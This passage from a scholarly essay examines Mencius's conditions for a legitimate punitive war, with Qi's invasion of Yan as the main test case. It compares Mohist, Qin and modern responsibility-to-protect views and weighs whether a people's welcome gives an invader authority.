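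Bell is more specific about what makes a ruler a tyrant. Mencius argues in 1A.7 that people need a secure livelihood before anything else. Bell concludes from this that the worst thing a government can do is deliberately deprive people of the means to live, by killing them, starving them or ignoring a plague. In his view, censorship and harsh treatment of dissidents would not justify an invasion. He thinks Confucians would have had more reason to intervene when a blockade cut off food to Kabul in 1996 than to invade Iraq in 2003.

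Bell's judgment on Iraq can be challenged because Saddam Hussein's government killed tens of thousands of Kurds in 1988. Bell can answer that those people were beyond rescue by 2003, and that an invasion must save people who are still in danger. But this answer works only if the purpose of an expedition is to rescue people rather than to punish a guilty ruler, since Saddam was still guilty fifteen years later.

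### The Mandate of Heaven and the responsibility to protect

The comparison with Mencius depends on which doctrine a writer means, humanitarian intervention or the responsibility to protect. Feng (2022), in *Ancient China and the Responsibility to Protect*, explains that European states developed humanitarian intervention in the nineteenth century to justify using force on behalf of Christians under Ottoman rule. This doctrine gives outsiders a right to intervene. The responsibility to protect starts from a state's duty to its own people, and under it outsiders should try peaceful measures first and help rebuild afterwards.

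Luke Glanville, an expert on the newer doctrine, connected it with early China in a 2010 article. As Feng reports, Glanville equates the Mandate of Heaven with "sovereignty as responsibility", the idea that a government's right to rule depends on how it treats its people. A tyrant who loses the Mandate also loses his protection against outsiders, so a benevolent ruler may wage a punitive war on him. Glanville thinks this idea declined partly because it was theoretically incoherent and partly because of the success of the Legalists, who wanted strong states governed by strict laws.

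The story of Ge suits this comparison well because Tang asked questions, sent animals and then sent farmers before he sent soldiers, roughly the order the modern doctrine recommends. Mencius's advice that Qi should set up a ruler for Yan and leave resembles the part of the doctrine about rebuilding.

But conditional sovereignty explains only why a tyrant may be attacked. The modern doctrine addresses who may attack separately, by leaving decisions about military force to the United Nations Security Council. Feng notes that China accepted the doctrine largely because it can veto any proposal there. Mencius had no council that could authorize or forbid Qi's entry into Yan.

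Twiss and Chan identify three important differences between the Confucian expedition and the modern doctrine:

- Confucians openly aimed to punish the tyrant and change the regime, as well as to rescue his people and help them rebuild.
- They would intervene against tyranny well short of genocide or large-scale massacre.
- They regarded intervention against severe tyranny as an obligation, not merely as something permissible.

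A duty to rescue would explain the tribes' complaint, since people who ask why a rescuer has put them last sound as if they think he owes them something. But a lower threshold for war combined with a duty to act would produce many more wars, and an ambitious king could claim that he was obliged to invade his neighbour.

Limits on how an army behaves could reduce this danger. In a companion article, *The Classical Confucian Position on the Legitimate Use of Military Force* (2012), Twiss and Chan find that Confucians prohibited attacking the defenceless, abusing prisoners, destroying civilian infrastructure and annexing territory without consent. Qi broke most of these rules in Yan. The ban on annexation is especially useful because it removes the main reward for a ruler who uses rescue as a pretext.

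Another way to limit the danger is to require that the victims ask for help. Canopy Forum's essay *The Right of Self-Defense in Confucianism* treats a rescue that oppressed people have requested as an extension of their own self-defence, so the rescuer exercises their right to use force and does not need his own. But the essay still reserves such missions for a benevolent ruler, because it holds that an ordinary one would surely abuse them for his own interests. A request from the people is therefore not enough, and the argument returns to the second view.

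### Why the welcome in Yan did not settle the matter

Yan is a difficult case for the third view. Its people fed Qi's army and, according to Sima Qian, Yan's soldiers did not fight. The missing sign was longing among distant peoples, none of whom complained that Qi had put them last. The other states instead prepared to attack Qi. Still, the people Qi claimed to be rescuing had welcomed it, and Mencius denied in 2B.8 that Qi had the standing to attack.

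A supporter of the rescue view could answer that the occupation had turned brutal by the time Mencius gave that reply, so the welcome no longer counted. But Mencius says he would have given Shen Tong the same condition before the war, and that condition concerned who the attacker was, not whether Yan's people would welcome him.

Kim argues that a punitive expedition is meant primarily to punish a ruler, not to save a people. He points out that Yan's offence in 2B.8 is the unlawful transfer of the state from Zikuai to Zizhi. If Yan's rulers broke the rules for transferring a state, their subjects' gratitude to an invader would be irrelevant.

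Punishing a wrongdoer requires an office that rescuing a victim does not. Anyone who can swim may pull a drowning man from a river, but the rescue ends once the man is safe. If someone pushed him in, the swimmer may not sentence the culprit. This is why Mencius compares the Heaven-appointed officer to a judge.

In 4A.17, Chunyu Kun, a debater from Qi, asks Mencius whether a man may give his hand to his drowning sister-in-law, since ritual forbids men and women to touch hands. Mencius says that only a wolf would let her drown. Chunyu Kun then asks why Mencius does not rescue the whole world, which is drowning too. Mencius replies that a drowning world must be rescued with the Way, and asks whether Chunyu Kun wants him to save it with his hand. The exchange is about Mencius's refusal to compromise for the sake of influence, not about invasion, but it suggests that he would not have accepted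 every argument from emergency, even when people were in real danger.

An older case supports Kim's distinction. In 576 BCE the ruler of Jin arrested the ruler of Cao, who had seized power by killing the rightful heir. Feng quotes the *Zuozhuan*'s explanation that the *Spring and Autumn Annals* has a special formula for the arrest of a ruler who has wronged his people. The entry for Cao lacks this formula. The other lords could therefore punish a usurper without claiming to rescue his subjects. The Cao ruler's offence closely resembles the one Mencius describes in 2B.8.

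Kim's explanation does not fit everything Mencius said about Yan. In 1B.11 Mencius tells King Xuan that Yan "was tyrannizing over his people, and your Majesty went and punished him". (The pronouns are Legge's; the Chinese names only Yan.) Here the offence is tyranny, the people expect rescue, and Mencius does not mention the abdication. He also combines the two aims when he describes Tang, who punished the rulers and consoled their people. In 3B.5 he says that King Wu saved the people of Shang from fire and water by seizing only their oppressors.

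Kim has since moved somewhat toward this view. In *The Violence of the Benevolent Ruler* (2023), he argues that Mencius and Xunzi shifted attention from ritual order to the people's well-being.

So the contrast between punishment and rescue is too sharp. Twiss and Chan's account, in which an expedition does both, is closer to how Mencius talked about war. He may have mentioned the abdication to Shen Tong and the tyranny to the king simply because Yan's rulers were guilty of both. But 1B.11 strengthens only the case that Yan was liable to attack, not the case that Qi was the right state to attack it. Mencius never tells King Xuan that the welcome entitled him to invade. He is guarded even in describing the welcome, since the phrase Legge translates as "the people supposed" (*yiwei* 以為) often introduces a mistaken belief.

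### Staged, mistaken and partial welcomes

An invader can arrange a welcome, because he controls the towns he has taken and his own officers usually write the first reports. Mencius was in Qi during the war, so he probably learned about the baskets of rice from people who wanted the invasion to look good. He himself warned about hegemons who use force while pretending to be benevolent, and a ruler who can do that will have little trouble finding a crowd to applaud him. Hui's *Confucian Pacifism or Confucian Confusion?* opens with this warning and sets beside it Lu Xun's story *Diary of a Madman* (1918), whose narrator finds "benevolence" and "righteousness" written all over a history book and then reads the words "eat people" between the lines.

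A sincere welcome is still easy to misread. King Xuan could have mistaken relief at the end of a civil war for a wish to have him as king, and farmers may bring out rice only in the hope that the soldiers will spare their barns.

The welcome may also come from only one faction. In Yan, the crown prince's party had good reason to cheer an army that came to remove Zizhi. A king riding through the streets would have seen mostly them, because Zizhi's supporters had reason to stay indoors. The argument from self-defence has a similar problem, since a defeated claimant to the throne may ask for help in the name of the people without speaking for them.

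Sometimes the people most in need of rescue are a minority, and the majority would fight to keep the rescuers out. Feng argues that early Chinese thinkers did not treat the protection of minorities as a separate cause for war, so Mencius probably never considered such a case. But the case is a serious difficulty for Bell, who requires "the people" to welcome the invaders. If most of a population supports a massacre, his condition could forbid anyone to stop it. To avoid this, he would have to count only the victims' welcome, which would mean that a welcome from one group is enough.

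Bell's requirement that the welcome last deals with some of these problems, because a frightened or deceived population is unlikely to stay grateful for long. It helps less before the expedition, because a ruler deciding whether to march cannot yet know how people will feel after a year of occupation. A more practical safeguard is to treat a welcome as permission only to end the tyranny, and to require separate consent for keeping the country.

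Feng describes a king who accepted this limit. In 598 BCE King Zhuang of Chu led an army into Chen after its ruler was murdered. He told the people not to be alarmed, because he had come only to punish the murderer's family. He executed the murderer, but then made Chen a dependency of Chu. One of his ministers objected that the other lords had followed him to punish a crime, and that he was now taking Chen for its riches. King Zhuang then gave Chen up. Mencius made much the same objection to King Xuan, but Xuan's army stayed in Yan until the people who had fed it rose against it.

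## Fourth view: the conditions rule out almost every real war

Supporters of the fourth view think Mencius described the Heaven-appointed officer mainly to deny the title to every king who might claim it. They can agree that such an officer needs Heaven's commission, a record of good government and a welcome from the people he invades. But they hold that no ruler of the time met these conditions, and that Mencius knew this when he set them. They read his remarks on Yan in the same way as passage 1A.6, where a new king of Liang asks who can unite the world. Mencius answers that a ruler who took no pleasure in killing people could do it, and adds that no living ruler fits that description.

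### Victory without bloodshed

The best evidence for this view is three passages in which Mencius attacks war and the people who are good at it. In 7B.4 he says that men who boast of their skill in drawing up troops and fighting battles are great criminals. He recalls that King Wu attacked the Shang with only three hundred chariots and three thousand guards. Wu told the people not to be afraid, because he had come to give them peace and was not their enemy. They bowed to the ground. Mencius explains that *zheng*, a punitive expedition, means correcting. Since every state wants this correction, he asks, in Legge's translation, "what need is there for fighting?"

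If people want a ruler to correct their state, he will not have to fight them, so serious resistance is a sign that the invader is not Heaven's officer. A king who expects a hard campaign should not invade. Few real wars could pass this test. But King Wu did bring chariots and guards, so Mencius was not imagining a world without armies.

This picture of King Wu conflicts with "Completion of the War", a chapter of the *Book of Documents* which says that his victory shed enough blood to carry pestles along. Mencius says in 7B.3 that it would be better to have no *Documents* at all than to believe everything in it, and that he accepts only two or three strips of this chapter. He asks how so much blood could have flowed when the most humane of men attacked the least humane.

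This is unconvincing as history. Another early account of the conquest, in the *Yi Zhou shu* (*Remaining Documents of Zhou*), claims more than 170,000 enemy dead. The figure is hardly reliable, but whoever recorded it did not think the victory was bloodless. Zhu Xi thought the *Documents* meant that the Shang soldiers had killed one another, and that Mencius spoke as he did because he feared later readers would draw the wrong lesson and become less humane. If so, Mencius was trying to stop future conquerors from citing King Wu as an excuse for slaughter, which would fit the fourth view well.

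The harshest of the three passages is 4A.14. Confucius's disciple Ran Qiu served the most powerful family in Lu and doubled its grain levy, and Confucius disowned him for it. Mencius reasons that if Confucius rejected men who enriched a ruler who did not govern humanely, he would have thought far worse of men who fought for one. The dead fill the fields in wars over land and the streets in wars over cities. *The Conflict Between War and Peace in Early Chinese Thought* translates Mencius's description of this as "teaching the earth how to eat human flesh". He says death is too light a penalty for such a crime and experts in war deserve the heaviest punishment. The men who build alliances between states come next, followed by those who open up wasteland for cultivation. Hui points out that the courts of the time promoted exactly these people.

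However, Mencius is condemning men who fight wars over land and cities for rulers who do not govern humanely. He does not say in this passage what a general who serves a humane king deserves. In the preceding passage, he honours the Grand Duke, an old man who joined King Wen because Wen looked after the aged. According to tradition, the Grand Duke was the chief strategist of the war against the Shang and the first lord of Qi.

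### Guo's positive and pragmatic pacifism

Guo's *Pacifism in Mengzian Political Philosophy* (2026) reviews three established ways of classifying Mencius and proposes a fourth. Realism treats relations between states as a matter of power. A realist can see humane government as a clever way to gain power, and Hui notes that it could serve as a weapon because it made people in other states willing to accept conquest. Just war theory permits wars that meet certain moral conditions, and Bell, Bai, and Twiss and Chan read Mencius this way. Just war pacifists accept such conditions in principle but hold that real wars almost never meet them.

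The fourth view usually takes the form of just war pacifism, but Guo thinks this puts the emphasis in the wrong place. He argues that the essence of Mencius's pacifism is a fundamental opposition to violence and a persistent effort to create a peaceful order through real politics, not a set of unattainable criteria. He calls this "positive-pragmatic pacifism".

The word "positive" comes from peace research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, negative peace is the absence of war or violence, while positive peace also includes cooperation, harmonious relations and human flourishing. Guo therefore wants to judge Mencius by his theory of humane government as well as by his remarks on war. On this approach, light taxes and secure farmland are part of a peace policy, because they remove the misery that leads to violence.

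Guo takes the "pragmatic" part from the German philosopher Olaf Müller. Müller recommends that people facing a crisis search hard for peaceful alternatives and distrust confident predictions that force will work. He does not try to prove that every conceivable war is wrong. Guo thinks this approach suits Mencius's flexibility. It would explain why Mencius advised the duke of Teng to strengthen his walls, and why he told King Xuan how to get out of Yan without first settling whether the king should have invaded.

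Mencius's meeting with Song Keng in 6B.4 also supports Guo. Song Keng was probably Song Xing, whom Fraser's *The Mozi and Just War Theory in Pre-Han Thought* describes as one of the few thinkers of the age to reject war entirely. He was on his way to persuade the kings of Chu and Qin to stop fighting each other by telling them that the war was unprofitable. Mencius praised his aim but objected to his argument. If the kings made peace for profit, he said, their subjects would learn to put profit ahead of humaneness and rightness. Mencius thus met an opponent of all war and corrected only his reasons. But someone who approved of the occasional punitive expedition would also have wanted to stop a war between Chu and Qin.

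Mencius said that Yan might be attacked and a murderer put to death, so "fundamental opposition to violence" is too strong a description of his view. In *中国古代儒家文献に見る反戦思想(3)*, an earlier part of his study of Confucian anti-war thought, Hamakawa (2017) finds that Mencius came close to the absolute pacifism of certain Han dynasty scholars. But Hamakawa concludes that Mencius was not an absolute pacifist, because he never criticized the wars of the ancient sage kings and took it for granted that rulers should subdue foreign peoples and those who did not understand Confucian teaching.

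*Gratian and Mengzi*, a comparison of Mencius with the medieval church lawyer Gratian, offers a more moderate description. Both men required a just cause, proper authority and the right intention for war. Gratian started from a presumption against injustice, because as a lawyer he wanted to sort just wars from unjust ones. Mencius started from a presumption against war, because as an adviser to rulers he cared more about avoiding bloodshed and building a lasting peace. This reading fits 2B.8 better than pacifism does, because a presumption against war puts the burden of proof on the ruler who wants to march but allows that he might meet it.

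### Paul and the pacifist gentleman

Paul (2026), in *The “Confucian” Ideal Person(ality) and Pacifism*, wants a pacifism with no exceptions, even for wars of defence. He looks for it in the *junzi* 君子, the "gentleman" or ideal person of Confucian ethics, who settles disagreements by argument and refuses to let power, fame or money guide him. Paul admits that the early Confucians were not pacifists. They justified attacking a state that gravely violated humaneness, even if it threatened nobody else, and saw such an attack as a defence of virtue. He claims only that a "slight modification" would make the *junzi* an ideal pacifist.

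One of Paul's arguments depends on a line in the *Xunzi*, which he takes to mean that people who assert things without giving reasons provoke quarrels. He infers by contraposition that people who do give reasons will not provoke violence, but the contrapositive is that people who provoke no quarrel have given their reasons. A well-reasoned argument could still end in a fight. Mencius's career is a fair counterexample, since he gave King Xuan excellent reasons to leave Yan and the king stayed until the people of Yan rebelled.

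Paul also appeals to Mencius's view that every human being possesses a "nobility of Heaven", which Paul compares to Kant's idea of human dignity. Paul argues that every war violates the dignity of some of the people caught up in it, so anyone who took dignity seriously would have to give up war. Mencius did not draw this conclusion. He allowed the chief judge to execute murderers, so he cannot have thought that deliberate killing always violates what Heaven has given a person. The change Paul needs is therefore not slight, because it would forbid executions by the judge to whom Mencius compares Heaven's officer.

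Paul's remarks on politics support the fourth view more than his ethics does. He says that no state has ever had a true rule of virtue, because rulers who seemed ideal gave in to the temptations of power, and circumstances kept other good people from ruling. If only a truly virtuous ruler may punish another state, and there has never been one, nobody has ever had the standing to do it. Paul wants to combine virtue with the rule of law and a division of powers, because he does not trust virtue alone to prevent war.

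### Kim's defence of the just war reading

Kurtis Hagen defends the sceptical position at book length in *Lead Them with Virtue*. According to Sungmoon Kim's summary in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book*, Hagen thinks it is a mistake to see the early Confucians as advocates of humanitarian intervention, because they wanted above all to win the world without coercion. Kim thinks this view deserves serious attention, but he defends the opposite conclusion in his 2023 article.

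The sceptics whom Kim answers there think early Confucians told stories of the bloodless victories of Tang and King Wu to show rulers how much they could achieve through self-cultivation and good government, not to justify aggressive war on moral grounds. Kim replies by giving the just war reading a firmer historical basis in the shift from ritual order to the people's well-being during the Warring States.

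Mencius inherited the punitive expedition from the Zhou order and gave it a new purpose, so he probably expected somebody to use it again. If he had wanted only to praise good government, he could have done so without saying who may attack a guilty state.

Mencius also expected a qualified ruler to appear. In 2B.13, as he leaves Qi, he says that a true king should arise every five hundred years, and that more than seven hundred have passed since the Zhou began, so one is overdue. He had told a disciple that Qi already had the land and people a true king would need. These remarks would make little sense if he had designed a standard that nobody could meet.

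The fourth view is therefore right about the rulers of Mencius's day, but wrong if it extends to all rulers. Mencius denied that any of these rulers was fit to punish another, and he probably hoped that his conditions would discourage them from trying. But he thought someone could fill the office of Heaven's officer, so he did not reject punitive expeditions in principle, even though his conditions ruled them out in his own day.

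### The Mohists' impossible test

The Mohists, followers of Mozi (active around 430 BCE), opposed aggressive war more systematically than Mencius did. One of their arguments begins with a man who steals peaches from an orchard. Everyone condemns him because he harms someone else to benefit himself. Stealing livestock is worse, and killing an innocent man for his clothes and sword is worse still. Yet when a ruler invades another state and does all this on a far larger scale, gentlemen praise him. The Mohists compared them to people who call a little black "black" and a lot of black "white".

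Fraser explains that the Mohists judged actions by whether they benefited everyone in the world. War almost always failed this test because it wasted lives and wealth on both sides. Warlike rulers could answer that Qi, Chu and a few other states had grown rich by conquest. The Mohists replied that nobody would call a man a doctor if his medicine cured four or five patients out of ten thousand. But they did not object to self-defence. In one story, Mozi walks for ten days and nights to talk the king of Chu out of attacking the small state of Song, while three hundred of his followers prepare to defend it.

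The Mohists' opponents raised the same precedents that King Xuan raised with Mencius, asking why Tang and King Wu had attacked their rulers if aggression was wrong. The Mohists answered that these were not wars of aggression (*gong* 攻) but punishments (*zhu* 誅), and that Heaven had ordered them. In their stories the sun comes out at night, blood falls from the sky and spirits arrive to promise victory. Fraser finds that the wars in these stories also have a good cause, an unselfish intention and a reasonable prospect of success, all of which modern just war theorists require. But a ruler who had to wait for public miracles could never launch a punitive war. Fraser thinks this may have been deliberate, since it prevented a ruler from claiming that Heaven had spoken to him in private.

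Another Mohist story closely resembles Mencius's reply about Yan. Lord Wen of Lu Yang wanted to attack the state of Zheng, whose people had murdered their rulers for three generations. Heaven had already sent Zheng three years of scarcity, and Lord Wen proposed to help with the punishment. Mozi asked him to imagine a father beating his good-for-nothing son with a cane. A neighbour then joins in with a heavy staff and says that he is only doing what the father wants. Even if the son deserves a beating, the neighbour has no standing to give it. Mozi also argues that the scarcity Lord Wen cited as proof of Zheng's guilt showed that Heaven had punished Zheng enough, a point Mencius does not make about Yan.

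Mencius's own test was easier to pass, because he thought Heaven showed its will through the people and not through miracles. A ruler who had not passed it could also more plausibly claim that he had.

Fraser also finds hints in the *Mozi* of a different justification for attacking a state. Two of its stories tell of a king and a minister who each attack one neighbour after another until other states join forces and destroy them. The Mohists neither praise nor condemn these alliances, but Fraser thinks they may have anticipated the idea that an alliance has the authority to act against a serial aggressor when a single ruler does not. He notes that the alliances resemble the states that planned to rescue Yan in 1B.11, though Mencius does not say whether those states would have been in the right.

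### Righteous arms

A powerful reply to the critics of war came from Qin, the western state that later conquered all the others. Its chief minister, Lü Buwei, sponsored a large compendium, *The Annals of Lü Buwei*, and his scholars finished its essays on war by 239 BCE. The essays defend "righteous arms" (*yi bing* 義兵), meaning military force used in a righteous cause, whether to attack or to defend.

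They began by arguing that nobody can abolish force. A household needs the whip, a state needs criminal punishments, and the world needs punitive war. Giving up arms because some rulers had lost their states through war would be like giving up food because some people had choked to death. They then rejected the idea that defence is always right and attack always wrong. Someone who defends every state under attack will end up protecting tyrants, and will have to kill innocent soldiers to do it. They concluded that the only sensible question was whether the cause was righteous.

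Fraser answers that this objection doesn't apply to the Mohists, who never said that every attack was wrong or every defence right. He also thinks the *Annals* makes war far too easy to justify. The heralds of a righteous army may accuse a ruler of killing innocent people, but also of heavy taxation or of abandoning the old canons, and most governments could face one of these lesser charges. The essays do forbid the army to kill civilians, burn houses, destroy crops or seize livestock, which is stricter than anything Mencius laid down in advance for Qi.

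Lü Buwei's scholars borrowed some of Mencius's most attractive images, writing that people look up to the righteous army as parents and submit before the soldiers have crossed blades. Mencius had used similar language to explain why a humane ruler hardly needs to fight, but in Qin it came to describe what an invader could expect. After Qin's victory, righteous arms became a major theme of its propaganda. Hui cites a speech about punishing those "without the Way", which an early text attributes to Bai Qi, a Qin general whom a modern historian calls "the super butcher".

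### Punitive war under the emperors

After Qin united China in 221 BCE, Mencius's restriction on rank lost most of its force. In his day no ruler had both the power to punish a state and the rank to do it. The *Sima Fa*, a military text of the fourth century BCE, describes how the ancient kings authorised an expedition by assembling the lords, reporting to Heaven, praying to the spirits of the mountains and rivers, and sacrificing to their ancestors. Fraser observes that the decline of the Zhou had put such authorisation out of reach. But an emperor had both an army and the rank of Son of Heaven. He claimed to be everyone's superior, so by the definition in 7B.2 he could call almost any attack a punishment.

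This is the background to Hui's objection that Confucian doctrine did little to keep imperial China peaceful. Hui argues that emperors followed the conquerors of the past in practice and used Confucian language to make their wars legitimate. Official doctrine assumed that the Son of Heaven was virtuous, so people who resisted him were by definition bandits who deserved punishment. Three of Hui's examples come from different dynasties:

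- Emperor Wu of the Han (reigned 141 to 87 BCE) made Confucianism the official ideology and launched huge campaigns against the Xiongnu, a people of the northern steppe. He described them as having human faces and animal hearts, which put them beyond the reach of benevolence.
- The Yongle emperor of the Ming sent armies to occupy Vietnam in 1406, although Vietnam was itself a Confucian state. He announced that he wanted only to punish rebellious bandits and relieve the people's suffering.
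- The Qianlong emperor of the Qing continued the conquest of the Zunghar Mongols in the eighteenth century, which ended in their near extermination. He declared that he did not approve of war but that this one was unavoidable.

None of this proves that Mencius would have approved, since he required a humane ruler and a willing people, and emperors who set out to exterminate their enemies met neither condition. Hui also cites Luke Glanville's judgment that Mencius framed his case for punitive war cautiously, to limit abuse, and that powerful states abused it anyway. But the Yongle emperor's two aims, punishing the guilty and comforting the people, are the ones Mencius praised in Tang, so the emperor could apply Mencius's words to himself without distorting them.

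### When the ruler judges his own case

Mencius's standard was very hard to meet but very easy to claim, because it depended heavily on virtue, and rulers tend to declare themselves virtuous. Making the standard stricter does not help. A king who already believes he is humane will not change his mind on hearing that Heaven's officer must be extremely humane, and he may even find the title more flattering.

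The Mohists' miracles had an advantage here, since a ruler could not honestly claim to have seen the sun at midnight, though a dishonest one could order his officials to report it. King Xuan had accepted a quick victory, a much weaker sign.

Mencius's question in 7B.4 seems to be a better safeguard, since everyone can see whether an army is meeting resistance. Xunzi turned the idea into something like a rule. In Fraser's account, Xunzi's true king does not attack well-defended cities or soldiers who resist. If a state's ruler and people delight in each other, he congratulates the state instead of invading it. A general could follow these instructions without judging his king's virtue.

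But if Sima Qian is right that Yan did not resist, a test based on popular resistance would not have ruled out Qi's invasion when King Xuan's army arrived. Qi would have failed the test only later, when the people rebelled against the occupation.

Mencius's treatment of King Wu also shows how easily people can turn such a test around, using their certainty of a ruler's virtue to dismiss evidence of what his army did. Mencius had a written record that Wu's victory was bloody, but he decided that the record must be false because Wu was humane. He could instead have concluded that Wu was less humane than tradition claimed. A minister who admired King Xuan could have dismissed the reports of killing in Yan the same way.

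Fraser sees similar circular reasoning in the doctrine of righteous arms. A ruler needed Heaven's authority before he could punish other states, but his success in conquering them came to count as proof of it. A warlord who defeated all his rivals could therefore declare that all his wars had been punishments. Fraser concludes that without the miracles the Mohists demanded, the doctrine could probably never justify an attack, and that Mencius was right to say that equals cannot punish one another.

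Strict conditions are more useful to people who are not planning the war. Mencius could not make King Xuan humane, but he could compare the king with Tang to his face, and the king had no good answer. The Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, thought this kind of criticism dangerous. Paul relates that he hated Mencius's teachings and had an edition of the *Mencius* made without the passages that encouraged people to hold to their own moral judgment against a ruler. Hongwu's son, the Yongle emperor, sent the armies into Vietnam.

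## Where the four views disagree, tested on Yan and other cases

All four views condemn Qi's occupation of Yan once Qi's army began killing and looting. They disagree about whether Qi could have been in the right before that, and much of the disagreement concerns the welcome Yan's people gave the invaders. Mencius seems to treat this welcome differently in different conversations.

### Attacking Yan and taking Yan

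In 2B.8 Mencius says that only a Heaven-appointed officer may attack Yan. But in 1B.10 he tells King Xuan, who was not one, to take Yan if its people will be pleased. If pleasing the people is enough, it is hard to see what the restriction in 2B.8 adds, but if the restriction holds, Mencius should apparently have told the king to withdraw.

The vocabulary suggests that Mencius was answering two different questions. Shen Tong asked about attacking Yan (*fa*), while the king asked about taking possession of it (*qu* 取). The opening lines of the two audiences, in the Chinese Text Project's Chinese text, also distinguish these verbs. Qi attacks Yan and defeats it in 1B.10, and attacks and takes it in 1B.11. Even if the king was wrong to attack Yan, he still had to decide what to do with it once he held it.

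Mencius's precedents fit less well with the explanation that he meant his test only for countries a king had already conquered. King Wen never overthrew the Shang, so he never had to decide whether to keep it, and King Wu's attack and annexation were parts of one decision.

The examples of Wen and Wu show that even a sage had to wait until the people were ready to leave the Shang. In 2A.1 Mencius explains why Wen, for all his virtue, never replaced the dynasty. Zhòu ruled not long after a great king, Wuding, whose good customs and policies had survived. Several worthy ministers still served Zhòu, so he lost his hold on the country slowly. The people were ready by the time of Wen's son Wu, and Mencius never suggests that Wu was a better man than his father. But since both kings were sages, their examples cannot show that a people's pleasure would entitle an ordinary ruler to invade.

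Another way to reconcile the passages is to read 1B.10 as advice to someone who has already done wrong. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. A driver who should not have been speeding must still stop to help the person he has hit. Mencius may have thought the invasion wrong and still told the king how to do the least harm from then on. This reading fits Guo's picture of a thinker who pursued peace through the politics of his day. It also bears on Tao's question of whether Mencius put chastening a tyrant or restoring order first. In 2B.8 he discusses who may chasten Yan's rulers, while in the two audiences he mostly tries to restore order.

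The difficulty is that Mencius told the king not only how to limit the damage but also that he might keep Yan, and the speeding driver gains nothing comparable. Mencius must have believed that a people's acceptance could repair a title that began in wrongdoing. He probably did believe something like this, since he served a king whose own family had taken Qi from its former rulers, and he thought this king could become a true king by governing well. But he was stricter about Shun, who in 5A.5 would have been a usurper if he had driven out Yao's son, even though the people preferred Shun.

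Zhan Kang (2016) offers a simpler solution in *先秦時代對侵略戰爭的證成*, a study of how early Chinese thinkers justified aggressive war. Zhan concludes that Mencius, like the Daoist thinker Zhuangzi, judged whether to fight such a war only by whether the enemy's people would welcome the invader. Heaven's officer would then be whoever the people welcome, and the two passages would give the same test.

Zhan's reading is hard to reconcile with Mencius's remark that Qi's war was one Yan attacking another, because Yan's people had welcomed Qi's army with food. Mencius may have made the remark only after the looting had ended that welcome. The text places the remark after the attack, and the next passage, 2B.9, begins with Yan's revolt, but nothing dates the remark more closely. If he made it while Yan's people still welcomed Qi's soldiers, Zhan's reading is wrong.

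Mencius's conversation with King Hui of Liang in 1A.5 counts more clearly against Zhan. The king wants to avenge his defeats by Qi, Qin and Chu. Mencius tells him to reduce punishments and taxes and leave his people time to farm. He then describes rival rulers who take their subjects away from the fields until parents freeze and starve. If the king went to punish such rulers, Mencius asks, who would oppose him? Mencius uses the same phrase for going to punish them (*wang er zheng zhi* 往而征之) in 1B.11 for King Xuan's campaign in Yan. In both conversations the enemy's people are suffering and unlikely to resist. But Mencius tells King Hui to reform his own government first, which would be unnecessary if their welcome were the only test.

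Some scholars' views would remove the need to reconcile the passages. Yoshinaga argues that Mencius's theory took shape as the Yan question developed, so the remarks could belong to different stages of his thinking. Brooks and Brooks doubt that the *Mencius* has a single author, so the remarks could come from different writers. Either explanation is possible, but the passages do not conflict enough to require one.

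The best reading is that 2B.8 concerns who may start a war, and 1B.10 concerns what an invader may do once he has won. Awkwardly, this means that the conquered people's consent could legitimise a conquest that Mencius would not have authorised. The reading would be refuted if Mencius told an unreformed ruler to invade because the people next door would be pleased. The closest passage is 1B.3, where he urges King Xuan to pacify the world in one burst of anger, but he names no target there and does not mention people welcoming an invader.

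### Whether a welcome gives authority or reveals it

If the people's welcome matters before a war, it might give the invader his authority, or it might be evidence that he already has authority from Heaven.

Tiwald argues that the people's response is only evidence. For a people to count as choosing when to rebel, he requires only that their judgments about how and when to do it play a significant part in making the rebellion legitimate. He finds that Mencius does not give them even this much. Tiwald compares letting the people decide to asking voters whom they want in office, and using their views as evidence to doing market research on the quality of one's work. An attentive parent may ask her children what they think of their teachers because their answers help her judge the teachers, but she does not let the children decide who should teach.

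People can love and esteem Heaven's officer, as Tiwald requires, without judging him fit to rule. Shun, for example, was devoted to his father, who was a terrible parent. Farmers who move to a state with lower taxes are looking after their families, and Tiwald does not think they are judging whether its ruler has the right to lead a war.

Tiwald regards this as a strength of Mencius's theory. People usually know more about how well they are living than about the political causes. A government can often mislead them about its leaders' courage or moral conviction, but it can rarely persuade them that they are safe and well fed when they are not. Tiwald leaves other questions to the prince considering intervention, such as whether it is likely to succeed and whether the ruler he means to remove is wicked or merely badly advised.

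Stephen Angle, whom Kim cites in his 2017 article, like others compares the people to a thermometer. But he also sees a tension, because Mencius believed that everyone could become a sage like Yao or Shun. If the farmers of Yan had the same moral capacities as a sage, it is hard to see why only their contentment should count, and not their judgment.

Mencius could answer that people need security before they can judge well. In 1A.7 he says that common people who lack a steady livelihood lose their steadiness of heart. A tyrant's victims would then be poor judges of who should replace him, though their misery would still be excellent evidence against him. But Mencius also wanted good rulers to feed their people and then teach them. People who had lived under such a ruler for years should be able to judge him, so this answer applies best to victims of misrule.

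The case for giving the people more authority starts from the choices they make. A family that leaves home for another state has made a decision and taken a risk, and so has a villager who carries rice to a foreign army. In 1B.7, Mencius explains how a king should decide whether to execute someone, and adds that this is why people can say the whole state killed the man, even though the king gave the order. This is perhaps the closest he comes to making popular agreement a source of authority. But the king must still investigate for himself, so the people's opinion is only evidence for his decision.

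The two interpretations give different answers when a welcome rests on a mistake. Suppose the people of Yan had cheered King Xuan because of a false rumour that he had abolished taxes in Qi. If a welcome gives authority, he had it at least until they learned the truth, but if a welcome only reveals a good ruler, he never had it. The interpretations also differ if he governed Yan well but its people hated foreign rule and wanted him gone. If the people's response is only evidence, he could argue that their anger was a misleading sign and point to other evidence of good government that Mencius accepted, such as old people wearing silk and eating meat. That argument would be irrelevant if his authority came from the people themselves.

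Mencius never discusses a case in which the people's feelings conflict with the other evidence, though such a case would do the most to settle the question. His statements favour Tiwald's view, since in 5A.5 Heaven gives the empire and the people's contentment shows that it has done so. But because Heaven does not speak, an invader whom the people reject has almost no better evidence of Heaven's will to appeal to. Their rejection should therefore stop him in practice, even if their approval alone could not have appointed him.

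### When the invader has to know

Tiwald's rule is that a ruler must win the people's love before he acts. He contrasts this with John Locke's theory, in which people considering a revolution have to speculate about whether Heaven would approve.

Mencius's descriptions of good rulers fit Tiwald's rule. The model ruler in 2A.5 and Tang in 1B.11 both have the devotion of people in other states before arriving there. But no surviving source reports that families were leaving Yan for Qi before the war, or that anyone in Yan wanted King Xuan as their king.

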